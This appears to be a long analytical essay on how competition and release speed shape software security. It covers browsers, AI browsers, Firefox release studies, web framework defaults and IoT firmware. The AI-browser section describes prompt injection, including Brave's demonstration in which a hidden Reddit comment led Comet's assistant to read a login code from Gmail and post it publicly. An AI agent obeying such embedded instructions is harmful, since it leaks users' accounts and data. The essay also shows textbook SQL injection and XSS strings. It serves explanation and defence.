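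Microsoft's near-monopoly also raised a problem that better code would not have solved. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Daniel Geer, Schneier, Gutmann and four colleagues argued that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture, in which one attack could spread to nearly every computer because nearly all of them shared the same flaws. They added that Microsoft tied its programs together to keep customers from leaving, which made the system more complex and so harder to secure. They wanted governments to avoid depending on a single operating system, for instance by capping its share of critical systems at half.

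The publisher was a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors, and Geer lost his job at a security firm whose clients included Microsoft. Neither fact settles whether the argument is right. Diversity has drawbacks, because an organisation with two systems has to maintain both, and an attacker who needs only one way in can choose the weaker. More browser brands don't guarantee diversity. Brave and most of the new AI browsers use Chromium, as Chrome and Edge do, so a flaw in Chromium can affect them all.

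### Competing on security

Internet Explorer users remained exposed to attack after Firefox arrived. Brian Krebs of the Washington Post counted 284 days in 2006 on which attack code was publicly available for critical, unpatched flaws in Internet Explorer 6 and earlier versions. He found nine such days for Firefox. Two years of competition had brought a new version of Internet Explorer, but many people still used the old one.

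When Google released Chrome in September 2008, it advertised security along with speed, and the comic book that introduced the browser explained its sandbox. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (2008), Barth, Jackson and Reis describe how the sandbox works. The rendering engine is the part of a browser most likely to contain exploitable mistakes, because it interprets whatever code a website sends. Chrome runs that engine in a separate process that Windows blocks from opening the user's files. If the engine needs something from the rest of the computer, it must send a request to a second part of the browser, which checks it. An attacker who takes over the rendering engine therefore usually needs a second flaw to get out of the sandbox.

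Java's sandbox had confined programs written in one language. Chrome's confined the browser's own code, on the assumption that it would contain mistakes.

Independent hackers' results gave Google some support. In 2009, contestants at Pwn2Own, a contest that pays people for breaking into common products, broke into Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari but not Chrome. Charlie Miller, who had won by breaking into Safari, said he knew of a flaw in Chrome but not how to exploit it. No contestant broke into Chrome until 2012. Contest results depend on which products contestants choose to prepare for, but the prizes gave them a reason to try Chrome. A 2011 comparison by the security company Accuvant also ranked Chrome first, but it deserves less weight because Google paid for it.

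Before Chrome, Internet Explorer 7 on Windows Vista had a weaker version of these restrictions, which mostly stopped a hijacked browser from changing files but let it read them. Firefox didn't start moving web pages into separate processes for ordinary users until 2016, after years of losing market share to Chrome. Rivals followed slowly because they had to rebuild old browsers, while Google could start with the lessons of the previous decade.

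Chrome's history fits de Cornière and Taylor's prediction that firms funded by advertising will compete on security. The complication is that Google kept investing in security after it had won. In 2018, when Chrome had well over half the market, it began to put each website in its own process so that one site could not steal another's data. A dominant firm still has a reason to keep the web safe if it earns money whenever people use it. That reason was much weaker for Microsoft, which sold Windows licences.

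### The race to ship AI browsers

In July 2025 the search company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an assistant that can read pages, click links and fill in forms. OpenAI followed in October with ChatGPT Atlas, and two days later Microsoft announced more AI features for Edge. Google put a similar assistant into Chrome and in January 2026 began letting some paying subscribers give it whole tasks.

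These products are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. A language model receives the user's request and the text of a web page as a single stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from content. If a page contains an instruction to open the user's email, the assistant may follow it. A sandbox like Chrome's offers little protection because the assistant acts through accounts the user has already opened and does not need to escape the sandbox.

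Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser in *Agentic Browser Security* (2025). Its researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet's assistant to summarise the page, it looked up the user's email address, requested a login code from Perplexity, read the code in the user's Gmail account and posted both the address and the code as a reply to the comment. Brave reported the flaw in late July, and Perplexity issued a first, incomplete fix within days. After publishing its findings in August, Brave said that the problem was still not fully solved. Brave had a commercial interest in embarrassing a rival, and that interest also led it to look for the flaw.

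LayerX, a company that sells browser security, tested browsers against about 100 known malicious pages and reported that Edge stopped 53% of them, Chrome 47%, Comet 7% and Atlas 6%. Comet and Atlas use the same underlying code as Chrome, but if the figures are right, they launched without protections that the makers of older browsers had spent years building, which suggests ordinary haste.

AI browser vendors have been more open about the danger than Netscape or Microsoft were in the 1990s. The day after Atlas came out, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved problem. In December 2025 the company wrote that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved, comparing it to scams, which people can reduce but not eliminate, and described training an AI attacker to find new injections before criminals did. Releasing a product with a weakness the vendor expects to be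 permanent goes further than selling first and fixing later, because a complete fix may not exist.

Companies in the race have moved at different speeds. In August 2025 Anthropic limited its Chrome extension to 1,000 testers, citing prompt injection. In its own tests, attacks had succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, which it still called a meaningful risk. If that rate held outside the laboratory, a hostile page would hijack about 100 of every 10,000 such assistants that read it.

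## Release speed tested on one product: Firefox

In June 2011 Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind Firefox, switched from releasing a major version of the browser about once a year to releasing one every six weeks, starting with Firefox 5. It did this partly to keep up with Chrome. The product and most of the people working on it stayed the same. In January 2012 Mozilla added the Extended Support Release, an edition for large organisations that began as a copy of Firefox 10 and then received little except security fixes.

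This makes Firefox the best natural experiment on release speed. Researchers can compare the browser before and after the switch, as well as two editions from the same developers that share most of their code. Anyone can read that code and, after a delay, the reports of its security bugs.

### Where the known flaws were

*Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) examined Firefox versions 5 to 20. The average version added 290,000 lines of code and removed 160,000, so about a tenth of the program changed every 42 days. Updates to the slow edition added an average of 4,700 lines. If haste made code less secure, the fast edition should have had many more vulnerabilities, most of them in the latest code.

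The researchers collected 617 security bugs that became public after the switch. They counted entries in Mozilla's bug database instead of CVEs, because one CVE can cover several bugs. They then sorted the flaws into three classes:

- Baseline flaws were already in the code that Mozilla had before the switch.
- Regressive flaws arrived in a later version but became public only after a newer version had replaced it.
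- New flaws affected the version that was current when they became public, and no earlier one.

| Firefox version | Baseline | Regressive | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 261 | 171 | 0 | 432 |
| 7 | 246 | 146 | 11 | 403 |
| 10 | 223 | 47 | 1 | 271 |
| 13 | 213 | 42 | 0 | 255 |
| 16 | 126 | 0 | 1 | 127 |
| 19 | 1 | 65 | 35 | 101 |
| 20 | 0 | 65 | 0 | 65 |

A flaw that affected several versions appears in several rows. The falling totals don't show that the code was improving, because Mozilla kept fixing known flaws and the data end around the release of version 20, which left little time to find flaws in the last few versions.

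On average, about 75% of the flaws in a version were baseline and 22% were regressive. Of the 617 distinct flaws, only 16% came from code written after the switch, and fewer than half of those became public while the version that introduced them was current.

The two editions also had similar numbers of known flaws. While both were available, 420 flaws affected the slow edition, and the same 420 plus 45 others affected the fast one, for a total of 465. Clark and colleagues concluded that rapid release had not made Firefox demonstrably more vulnerable.

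Some of the paper's figures are less reassuring. An average of 22 flaws became public every six weeks before the switch and 30 afterwards, an increase of 36%. The six-week totals ranged from 0 to 76, so the rise could be chance. It could also reflect more searching, since most of the flaws were in older code. The paper also cites a study of Firefox's ordinary defects, which found that the number per line of code held steady from version 5 to version 9 and had doubled by version 12.

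The slow edition is also an imperfect comparison because Mozilla copied it from fast versions 10 and 17, so much of its code had gone through the same six-week schedule. Comparing the editions shows what happened when Mozilla kept adding code for up to a year, but not whether the same developers would have written safer code with more time.

On average, the fast edition contained up to 780,000 lines that the slow edition lacked, or about 15% of the program. The 45 flaws found only in the fast edition were about 10% of all the flaws found in that edition. By this rough comparison, the added code had somewhat fewer known flaws for its size than the rest of the program, but people had also had less time to search it.

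### The honeymoon

Three of the same researchers had already studied how long new software goes before anyone finds a flaw in it. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs and compared the time until each release's first exploitable flaw became public with the time between its first and second flaws. If people were equally likely to find a flaw on any day, the first wait would be longer in about half of the releases. It was longer in 62%.

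The researchers call this early quiet period the honeymoon and attribute it to the time attackers need to learn an unfamiliar program. Releases that reused more old code had shorter honeymoons, which fits this explanation.

The median honeymoon lasted 110 days, more than two and a half times the six-week Firefox cycle. A flaw in new code would therefore usually become public only after a later version had come out, and would then count as regressive in the Firefox study. The study would have found few new flaws even if the latest code had been worse than the old.

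In the Firefox study, Clark and colleagues treat the honeymoon as real protection, because attackers have to keep relearning code that constantly changes. This is partly right, since a flaw nobody has found does no harm. But a new version inherits most of the previous version's code, including its undiscovered flaws. Public reports also leave out any flaws that attackers found and kept secret.

### What AI searches found in 2026

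In 2026 Mozilla searched Firefox for security flaws far more thoroughly than anyone had before. Its main automated method had been fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to see whether it fails. Fuzzing tests some parts of the code poorly, and experts who can find flaws by reading code are scarce. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), a search with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. An early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

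Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains how the model looks for a bug in a chosen file, then writes and runs a test to prove that the bug is real, which removes most false alarms. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The 617 bugs that Clark and colleagues studied had taken nearly two years to find.

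Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Because of Firefox's sandbox, most could not have been used on their own to take over a computer. But they show how many flaws can remain in a program after years of expert attention, so the public record from 2011 to 2013 provides little evidence about the flaws Firefox actually had.

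The search also found some very old flaws. Mozilla published 12 of the reports, and these include a 15-year-old flaw and a 20-year-old one. The older flaw was introduced around 2006, when Firefox still had long release cycles. It remained through those cycles and about 145 rapid releases, despite constant changes elsewhere in the program.

These reports are not enough to determine whether the fast schedule produced worse code. Mozilla calls its choice of reports somewhat arbitrary, and it has not published the ages of all 271 flaws. If researchers dated each flaw and allowed for how much code survives from each year, they could make a much better comparison than was possible in 2014.

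AI searches may also shorten the honeymoon, because a model can examine new code as easily as old. That helps Mozilla, which planned to scan changes as developers submit them, but it would also help attackers. Security fixes took up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort by November 2026, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). By then another model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, had found 81 more flaws.

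### Bugs, crashes and testers

Users find ordinary bugs sooner than vulnerabilities because they run into the bugs without looking. In *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2012) compared Firefox 3.6 and 4, released on the old schedule, with versions 5 to 9, released on the new, faster one. They found no significant difference in bugs reported per day after release or in daily crashes. Developers fixed bugs faster under the new schedule.

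However, when the faster releases crashed, they did so significantly sooner after the user started them. An extended version of the study by Khomh, Adams and colleagues attributes some of the results to harder bugs that developers passed on to later versions. Crashes matter for security because the memory errors that cause them are often ones attackers can exploit. But the study covered only two major versions from the old schedule, so it could easily have missed a moderate change in quality.

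After Firefox sped up its releases, testers used fewer different tests but ran them more often. Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues analysed 312,502 runs of Mozilla's mostly manual tests in *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (2013). Testers used almost 1,100 different tests on Firefox 4 and its updates, 270 on Firefox 5 and about 100 on Firefox 12. The median number of test runs a day rose from 51 to 127.

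The number of people testing also fell, from 6,010 across the five older major versions to 105 across the first nine rapid releases. Mozilla nearly doubled its team of contract testers to compensate. One of its test engineers thought the narrower focus was a strength because testers could study the riskiest areas in depth, but also said that Mozilla now often heard about problems only after release, "turning our release early adopters into beta testers".

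The schedule may not explain all of this, because other Mozilla projects competed for volunteers and some automated tests did not appear in the database. The researchers also didn't measure security. Still, frequent releases could plausibly let flaws through by making the group of testers smaller and less varied.

### Frequent release and rushed release

A company can release software often without spending less time on each change. Under Mozilla's six-week schedule, a new version spent six weeks in development, six being stabilised and six in public beta testing. Mozilla worked on several versions at once, so users received one every six weeks even though each took about 18 weeks to prepare. About 100,000 people used a version during development, about a million during stabilisation and about 10 million during beta testing, before its general release to more than 100 million.

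Jesse Ruderman, who worked on Firefox's security, argued in *Rapid releases and security* (Ruderman, 2011) that this system reduced haste. Developers can't add features to a release after its freeze date. When the next release was a year away, they had a strong reason to squeeze in half-finished work before the freeze. When it was only six weeks away, they could wait for it. The security team could also hold back a risky feature with less argument, and it no longer had to review 20 features in one month.

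Ruderman knew the process well, but he was writing only a few months after the switch and gave no figures on rushed features. Later changes at Mozilla suggest that the pressure eased but did not disappear. Mozilla's *Moving Firefox to a faster 4-week release cycle* (2019) lists many requests to bring features to market sooner among the reasons for the change. Developers who miss a release can also ask for an "uplift", which moves their change into an earlier version and shortens its testing.

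Mozilla moved Firefox to a two-week release cycle in September 2026, partly to reduce the demand for uplifts. *Mozilla moves Firefox to a 2-week release cycle in September* (Brinkmann, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement, which calls the change an experiment and says that "work that is not ready should not be rushed". According to Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026), Firefox will not gain features twice as fast. Firefox 152 needed up to six extra updates between scheduled releases, and Mozilla hopes to need fewer. Mozilla also warns that volunteers could burn out as the quiet periods between releases get shorter.

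The Firefox studies are therefore evidence about frequent releases that still went through their testing stages. They can't show what happens when a company cuts six weeks of testing to launch before a rival, as it might in a product race.

### Silent updates

Frequent releases did not reach everyone at once. Figures that a reader posted under Ruderman's article in 2011 show that 60% of Firefox users had an outdated version, and almost 30% had versions that Mozilla no longer supported. Mozilla had just released an update, and many people were still installing it. Another commenter estimated that the share of users on the unsupported versions 4 and 5, then about 23%, was falling by 1.4 percentage points a day.

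At that pace, the last of these users would have updated after about 16 days. For every 100 million Firefox users, the 23 million on those two versions would have waited an average of eight days, a total of almost 190 million days of exposure. If an automatic update had reached them evenly over four days, the total would have been 46 million days.

A browser with silent updates downloads a new version in the background and switches to it at a restart, without asking the user. *The Attack of the Clones* reports that Chrome has updated automatically since 2008 and Firefox since version 15 in August 2012. It also found, using data from 8.4 million computers, that programs that update themselves were patched faster. Khomh and colleagues found that even before Firefox updated silently, users adopted versions released every six weeks faster than older ones, so frequent releases may also have sped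 up updating.

Silent updates can still leave a computer vulnerable. It may have a forgotten second copy of a program, or another program that includes the same vulnerable code, and an attacker may be able to open the outdated copy. Some organisations also turn automatic updates off in case a new version breaks their internal systems. The slow edition of Firefox gives them security fixes without new features, but Ruderman pointed out that some protections depend on changes too deep to add to an old version. One such change, in Firefox 3.6, made many crashes in the page-layout code impossible to exploit.

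Delay is also becoming more dangerous. Mozilla puts security fixes into its public code for volunteers to test before most users receive them, which gives attackers time to study them. In 2011 a fix that followed the normal path took 12 to 18 weeks to reach users, although Mozilla sped up many urgent ones. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that AI is now shortening the time attackers need to turn a published fix into a working attack on older versions, and that Mozilla has seen signs that the model GLM 5.3 can do this.

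## Web application frameworks and their insecure defaults

A web framework supplies code that nearly every website needs to read forms, store records in a database and turn them into pages. Its makers also choose the defaults, meaning what the framework does when a programmer gives no instruction, and one bad default can put the same vulnerability on thousands of sites. Mozilla can send a repaired Firefox to everyone who uses it, but a framework's makers have less control because many of the important flaws are in websites that other people have built with it.

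These tools also provide a test of Anderson's argument that platforms competing for developers are reluctant to impose protections that make developers' work harder.

### Two common flaws

Most websites keep their data in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a programmer builds a query by joining pieces of text:

```
"SELECT * FROM members WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

A visitor who types `Ann` gets Ann's record. But typing `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every member's record. This is SQL injection. The safe version sends the query and the name separately:

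```
query("SELECT * FROM members WHERE name = ?", name)
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the visitor's text. The database now treats that text only as a name and finds no member called `' OR '1'='1`.

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a similar mistake in a web page:

```
"<p>Hello, " + name + "</p>"
```

If a visitor has registered the name `<script>alert('Hi')</script>`, the browser of anyone who opens the page runs it as a program. This one only displays a greeting, but another could use the site in the reader's name. The remedy is to escape the text:

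```
"<p>Hello, " + escape(name) + "</p>"
```

Escaping replaces each `<` with `&lt;`, which browsers show as an angle bracket and don't treat as the start of a command.

Both remedies take seconds to write, so a hurried programmer saves almost no time by leaving one out. But a large site needs them in hundreds of places, and missing one is enough to let an attacker in.

### PHP's automatic variables

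Rasmus Lerdorf began PHP as a set of tools for his own website. In Yank's *Interview*, he attributed its appeal to finding the shortest path to a working site, which helps people who need something running by Friday. A setting called register_globals shortened the path further by turning every field that a visitor submitted into a variable, a named value that the program could use at once. Consider this program:

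```
if (password_is_correct()) { $authenticated = true; }
if ($authenticated) { show_private_page(); }
```

With the setting on, a visitor could add `authenticated=1` to the page's address and see the private page without a password. The safe version sets `$authenticated` to false before the first line.

PHP's developers published a similar example when they released version 4.1.0 and announced that they would discourage the setting. They wrote that secure code was possible, but that "PHP makes it too easy to write insecure code". Lerdorf opposed switching the setting off by default. He told Yank that it was "one of the features that brought people to PHP", and that programmers who failed to check visitors' input would write insecure programs either way. PHP could also warn them about variables they had forgotten to set. Edge (2006) replied in *The state of PHP security* that such warnings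 usually went to a log file that people might rarely read.

Lerdorf's remark connects the setting with adoption, but he did not say that he chose it to beat a rival. He mentioned competing products mainly to complain about their advertising budgets and growing complexity. He made his early decisions in haste, but not because of competition. He said that PHP had one user at the time, himself, and that he wanted to finish by five o'clock and go to the cinema.

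There is better evidence of competition among web hosting companies. In April 2002, PHP 4.2.0 turned register_globals off for new installations. The next month, a user complained on PHP's bug tracker (2002) that their hosting company refused to turn it back on. One PHP developer suggested finding another host. A second called the setting a big source of security holes, but said the company should enable it if it "wants to stay in business". By 2006, according to Edge, many hosts had it on because customers demanded it. Customers noticed at once when their old programs stopped working, but could hardly see the added risk of attack. This fits the idea that firms compete on what buyers can observe, although the evidence is only one exchange and a journalist's account.

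### Mass assignment in Rails

Ruby on Rails offered a similar shortcut, called mass assignment. One line of code could copy everything in a submitted form into a database record:

```
User.new(params[:user]).save
```

David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of Rails, explained the idea behind mass assignment in *Finding the shortcut and using it effectively*, a post on dhh.dk from April 2004, before Rails was released. Adding a field to a website, such as a user's instant-messaging name, could mean changing five layers of code. With mass assignment, a programmer had to change only the form and the database table.

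Within six hours a reader pointed out that visitors could now change every property of their user record, including those not on the form. Charles Miller, another programmer, compared the danger to PHP's automatic variables. Hansson agreed that PHP had probably gone "too far into the land of convenience over security", but he rejected "forcing tedious work on the developer" as a way to make people think about security.

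Hansson offered to add a way to list the fields that visitors must not change. A reader named Luke Holden wanted a list of the fields they could change, with everything else blocked. The two designs differ most when a programmer forgets to list a field. Leaving a permitted field off Holden's list breaks part of a form, so somebody complains, but leaving a forbidden field off Hansson's list doesn't affect how the form works, and visitors can still change that field.

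Hansson justified the shortcut by the work it saved and did not mention a race with other frameworks. But one reader wrote that Rails was swinging the choice between the languages Ruby and Python in Ruby's favour, so convenience could attract developers whether or not Hansson intended it to.

Eight years later the shortcut caused security problems at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. According to GitHub's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2012), a user called Homakov opened a discussion on the Rails project's page about how widespread the weakness was. The next day he privately reported a vulnerability to GitHub, which fixed it. Two days after that, on 4 March, he exploited a different vulnerability without warning.

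GitHub let users register a public key, which identifies a person's computer when it sends in code. *How Homakov hacked GitHub and the line of code* explains that mass assignment let Homakov change the owner of his key, so that GitHub treated it as belonging to a member of the Rails team. He then added a file to Rails to demonstrate the flaw. GitHub's *Public Key Security Vulnerability and Mitigation* (2012) puts the attack at 8:49 a.m. and the repair at 9:53 a.m., and reports that he compromised three accounts. GitHub suspended him but found no malicious intent.

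On 21 March Hansson, writing as dhh (2012) in *Strong parameters*, announced a new default for Rails 4.0. Programmers would have to name the permitted fields:

```
User.new(params.require(:user).permit(:name, :email)).save
```

If they forgot, Rails would stop with an error. This was close to what Holden had requested in 2004. Lack of time can't explain the long delay, because one line of code could already impose such a rule on a whole application, as a contributor to the Rails discussion forum had pointed out in *Mass Assignment Vulnerability*. Making the rule the default meant extra work for every Rails programmer, which Hansson had resisted from the start.

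### Nine versions of one website

Ideally, researchers would test whether such choices affect security by giving similar programmers the same job and different tools. *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (Finifter and Wagner, 2011) came close by examining programs from an earlier contest, in which nine professional teams each had 30 hours to build the same small community website. Nobody had told the teams to concentrate on security. Finifter read all the programs, and the researchers also attacked them with an automated tool. Together the two methods found 91 vulnerabilities.

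| Language | Vulnerabilities in each team's website | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 4, 5, 8 | 17 |
| PHP | 10, 10, 12 | 32 |
| Perl | 4, 5, 33 | 42 |

Every Java site had fewer vulnerabilities than every PHP site, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.033). But across Java, PHP and Perl together, language had no significant effect. The gap between the best and worst Perl teams was far larger than the gap between the average Java and PHP teams, mainly because the worst Perl team had no protection against XSS. The teams had also chosen their own languages, so Java may have attracted more careful programmers.

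The results for individual protections are more useful. Finifter and Wagner sorted them by how much a programmer has to remember:

| Level | What the programmer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | Nothing, and can't remove it | Form tokens in Java's Spring Web Flow |
| Opt-out | Nothing, but can turn it off | Django's automatic escaping |
| Opt-in | Turn it on once | A secure password-storage component |
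| Manual | Call it every time | An escaping function |

Four teams used frameworks that offered secure password storage as an opt-in feature, and all four stored passwords insecurely. Only one team's framework provided it by default. That team stored passwords safely, even though its site had 33 other vulnerabilities.

Protections that programmers had to add by hand often failed because people forgot to add them. For 30 of the 91 vulnerabilities, the team had used the right defence correctly elsewhere in the same program. These programmers knew what to do, so more training probably wouldn't have helped much.

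The study also covered cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a command to another site where the visitor is logged in. A site can block this by putting a secret token in each form and rejecting requests without it. Only two of the nine sites were built with frameworks that supported this defence, and they were the only two that resisted the attack. A match this exact would happen by chance once in 36 times (p = 0.028). But one of the two frameworks offered only manual support, which weakens the result as evidence for automatic protection. Finifter and Wagner also ran 19 statistical tests, of which about one should look significant by chance, and they call even their strongest results suggestive.

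The study suggests that a tool's defaults can determine which protections a site ends up with. It can't show how haste affects security, because all nine teams had the same 30 hours.

### Thousands of public reports

Scholte, Balzarotti and Kirda, in *Quo Vadis?*, collected a much larger sample of 5,222 XSS and 4,810 SQL injection entries from the National Vulnerability Database, up to 2009. Reports rose steeply between 2004 and 2006 and did not fall significantly afterwards. Attacks had not become more sophisticated. Most published example attacks used the simplest possible text, with no attempt to get around a defence, which suggests that programmers had often provided none. The number of reports stayed high mainly because more applications were vulnerable.

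The researchers traced 197 of these flaws in the most affected open-source applications. About 40% were in the first version, and developers added the other 60% later. A rush to launch could therefore account for fewer than half of the flaws, though a rush to add features could account for others.

Scholte, Balzarotti and colleagues (2012) compared programming languages in *An Empirical Analysis of Input Validation Mechanisms in Web Applications and Languages* and estimated each language's popularity from sites that host open-source projects.

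| Language | Share of applications | Share of SQL injection reports |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | 52% | almost 80% |
| Java | 10% | 0.5% |

PHP also accounted for 52% of XSS reports, the same as its share of applications. Careless programmers should have produced extra XSS too, so it is hard to blame them for all of PHP's SQL injection. Java converts text to a number only if the text is a valid number, so an attacker can't put a database command in a field for the year. The researchers checked 248 inputs through which attackers could inject SQL into PHP applications. They found that 68% should have held only numbers, yes-or-no values or choices from a fixed list, so checking the type of the data would have stopped those attacks.

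Scholte and colleagues acknowledge that Java programmers may nevertheless be more careful. Java's tiny share of reports may also make it look more secure than it is, because companies write many Java applications for their own use, and flaws in those seldom get a CVE.

Data from live websites show a smaller gap. According to Dark Reading's *Security tradeoffs in web app development platforms*, the testing company WhiteHat found SQL injection flaws in nearly 40% of sites built with ColdFusion, compared with 14 to 15% of those built with two Java tools. Sites using Perl and PHP had more vulnerabilities than those using Java and Microsoft's .NET but fixed them quickly, while the Java and .NET sites took longest to fix theirs.

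### After the defaults changed

PHP's decision to turn register_globals off by default took effect slowly because it did not change existing installations. Most PHP code relied on the setting, and disabling it everywhere would have broken many sites. In January 2007 a researcher found an SQL injection flaw in an 11-day-old version of the blogging program WordPress. According to CERIAS's *As if we needed more evidence that register_globals is bad*, the attack appeared to work only with register_globals on, and some hosts still enabled it nearly five years after the default changed. PHP removed the setting in version 5.4, released in March 2012.

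In *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of PHP Web Application Security*, Doyle and Walden followed 14 widely used PHP applications and found that vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code fell 29%, from 28.12 in 2006 to 19.96 in 2010. The new default had already been in place for four years by 2006, so it can't explain much of the drop.

PHP's first attempt at automatic protection against injection failed. Lerdorf had grown tired of telling programmers to escape quotation marks before putting text into a database, so he made PHP escape them in all incoming text. This feature, called magic quotes, changed the text before it was clear whether it would end up in a database, a web page or an email. Edge wrote that the feature gave only the illusion of preventing SQL injection.

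Django, from version 1.0 in 2008, and Rails, from version 3.0 in 2010, escape text as they insert it into a page, when its destination is known. A programmer who wants to insert real HTML has to say so in the code. The protection usually requires no effort from developers, which may explain why they accepted it more readily than the loss of register_globals. But text placed inside a page's JavaScript code needs different treatment, and in 2011 Finifter and Wagner could find no framework that provided it.

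Both frameworks also adopted built-in tokens against forged requests. If a programmer leaves the token out of a form, the form now doesn't work, so the programmer learns of the mistake before an attacker does. Neither change has a good before-and-after count. The evidence for them is the contest data and the fact that they expose mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Google went further internally. Kern (2025) argues in *Safe Coding* that training developers and hunting for bugs have not reduced such flaws enough, and that the tools should make the mistakes impossible. In Google's approach, the function that writes to a web page accepts only a special type of value, which programmers can create only through code that escapes the text or otherwise guarantees its safety. If they pass it ordinary text, the program won't compile. A similar interface for databases keeps visitors' text out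 of the query. Google told the US standards agency NIST that these interfaces effectively stop its developers from writing code that is even potentially open to XSS or SQL injection. Memory-safe languages such as Rust apply the same principle to memory errors.

Google's claim concerns its own products, and the company gave NIST no rates from before and after the change. Google is also unusual in that it can require tens of thousands of employees to use an inconvenient interface, whereas a developer who dislikes a public framework can choose another.

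### Where these flaws stand now

Two well-known lists published in 2025 seem to differ on how serious these flaws still are. Injection fell from third in 2021 to fifth in the Top 10 from OWASP, a non-profit that promotes software security, according to heise online's *Awareness for Web Security*. But MITRE's list of the most dangerous software weaknesses put XSS first, SQL injection second and CSRF third. MITRE based its list on 39,080 CVEs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed*.

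OWASP ranks categories of flaws relative to one another, so injection can drop from third to fifth because other problems grew, even if the share of websites with injection flaws stayed the same. The categories also change. OWASP merged XSS into injection in 2021, so injection's rank includes XSS only from that year on. Two of the ten categories come from a survey of practitioners, according to Radboud University's *OWASP Top Ten*.

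Raw counts are no better a guide to the risk on a typical site. Linux Pro Magazine's *Web App Offense* counted 6,580 CVEs for XSS by October 2011, out of 51,353 in all. By August 2026, CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input During Web Page Generation ('Cross-site Scripting')* listed 67,302 vulnerabilities of this type, about ten times as many. But the whole catalogue had also grown. The 39,080 CVEs behind MITRE's 2025 list alone equal about three quarters of all those issued by October 2011. The figures do show that programmers still make these mistakes in large numbers, long after popular frameworks began to prevent them. Old sites keep running, and people also write new ones without a framework or bypass its protections.

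OWASP's top category in 2025 was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they shouldn't. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* reports that a related weakness, missing authorization, rose five places to fourth on MITRE's list. Better defaults can help less here, because a framework can escape every piece of text without knowing what a site is for, but only the site's developers can decide which users may read which records.

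## Connected devices: repeated measurements of what was sold

People who buy an internet camera or a home router can rarely read or change its firmware, the software stored in the device, the way a programmer can with a web framework. But makers post firmware on their websites so that customers can update their devices, and researchers have downloaded it in bulk and taken it apart. Their studies measure what companies sold, so they avoid much of the bias in counts of reported vulnerabilities.

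### Many models and few updates

Device makers usually get paid only when they sell the device, so later updates reduce the profit from that sale. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, patches are cheap because a vendor spreads their cost over many copies. Device makers often lose this advantage because they sell many models. Yu, Del Nin and colleagues (2022), in *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996*, collected firmware for 4,470 products from 38 suppliers, including 663 from Netgear. Suppose it costs $50,000 to adapt and test a patch for one model. That is 10 cents a unit if the model sold 500,000 units, but if it sold 20,000, it is $2.50, which could be much of the profit on a $30 router.

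Device makers save money by reusing software. A chip manufacturer supplies a software development kit, a bundle of drivers, libraries and tools that often includes a version of Linux, and the device maker adds its own features and brand. *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a report by Censys, which scans the internet for exposed devices, argues that frequently nobody in this chain takes responsibility for updating the kit. The firmware comes as a single signed file, so the owner can't replace one faulty part, and any flaws that remain when the maker stops supporting the product are permanent.

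Buyers can compare routers' speed and price in a shop, but not their security. Makers also advertise routers as "plug and play", which Censys thinks encourages people to assume that a working connection is secure.

### Mirai and its victims

A botnet is a group of hijacked machines that one operator controls. Three men built the Mirai botnet in 2016 as part of a protection racket, according to Censys. They flooded servers for the game Minecraft with traffic and sold the owners protection against such attacks.

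*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) describes how Mirai spread. An infected device contacted random internet addresses and looked for Telnet, an old service for controlling a computer with typed commands. When it found a device running Telnet, it tried ten logins picked at random from a list of 62. Many were factory defaults, such as the password 888888 on Dahua video recorders. If a login worked, the infected device reported it to a server, and another program logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device then started scanning too.

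If every login on the list was equally likely to come up, a device that used one of them had a 10 in 62 chance of infection on each visit, or 16%. After ten visits the chance was

1 − (52/62)¹⁰ ≈ 83%.

The researchers monitored traffic to 4.7 million internet addresses and recognised Mirai by a quirk in its messages. Mirai began spreading on 1 August 2016 and infected about 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. In September it stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 devices, and in late November it briefly reached 600,000.

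Most of the infected devices were far from the people they harmed. On 21 September, 41.5% of them were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, while about half of the victims researchers later identified were in the United States. In October, an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably aiming at gaming services that used Dyn. The owner of a camera in Colombia could therefore have helped cut off PayPal's customers, probably without noticing. Neither the owner nor the camera's maker had much financial reason to prevent it.

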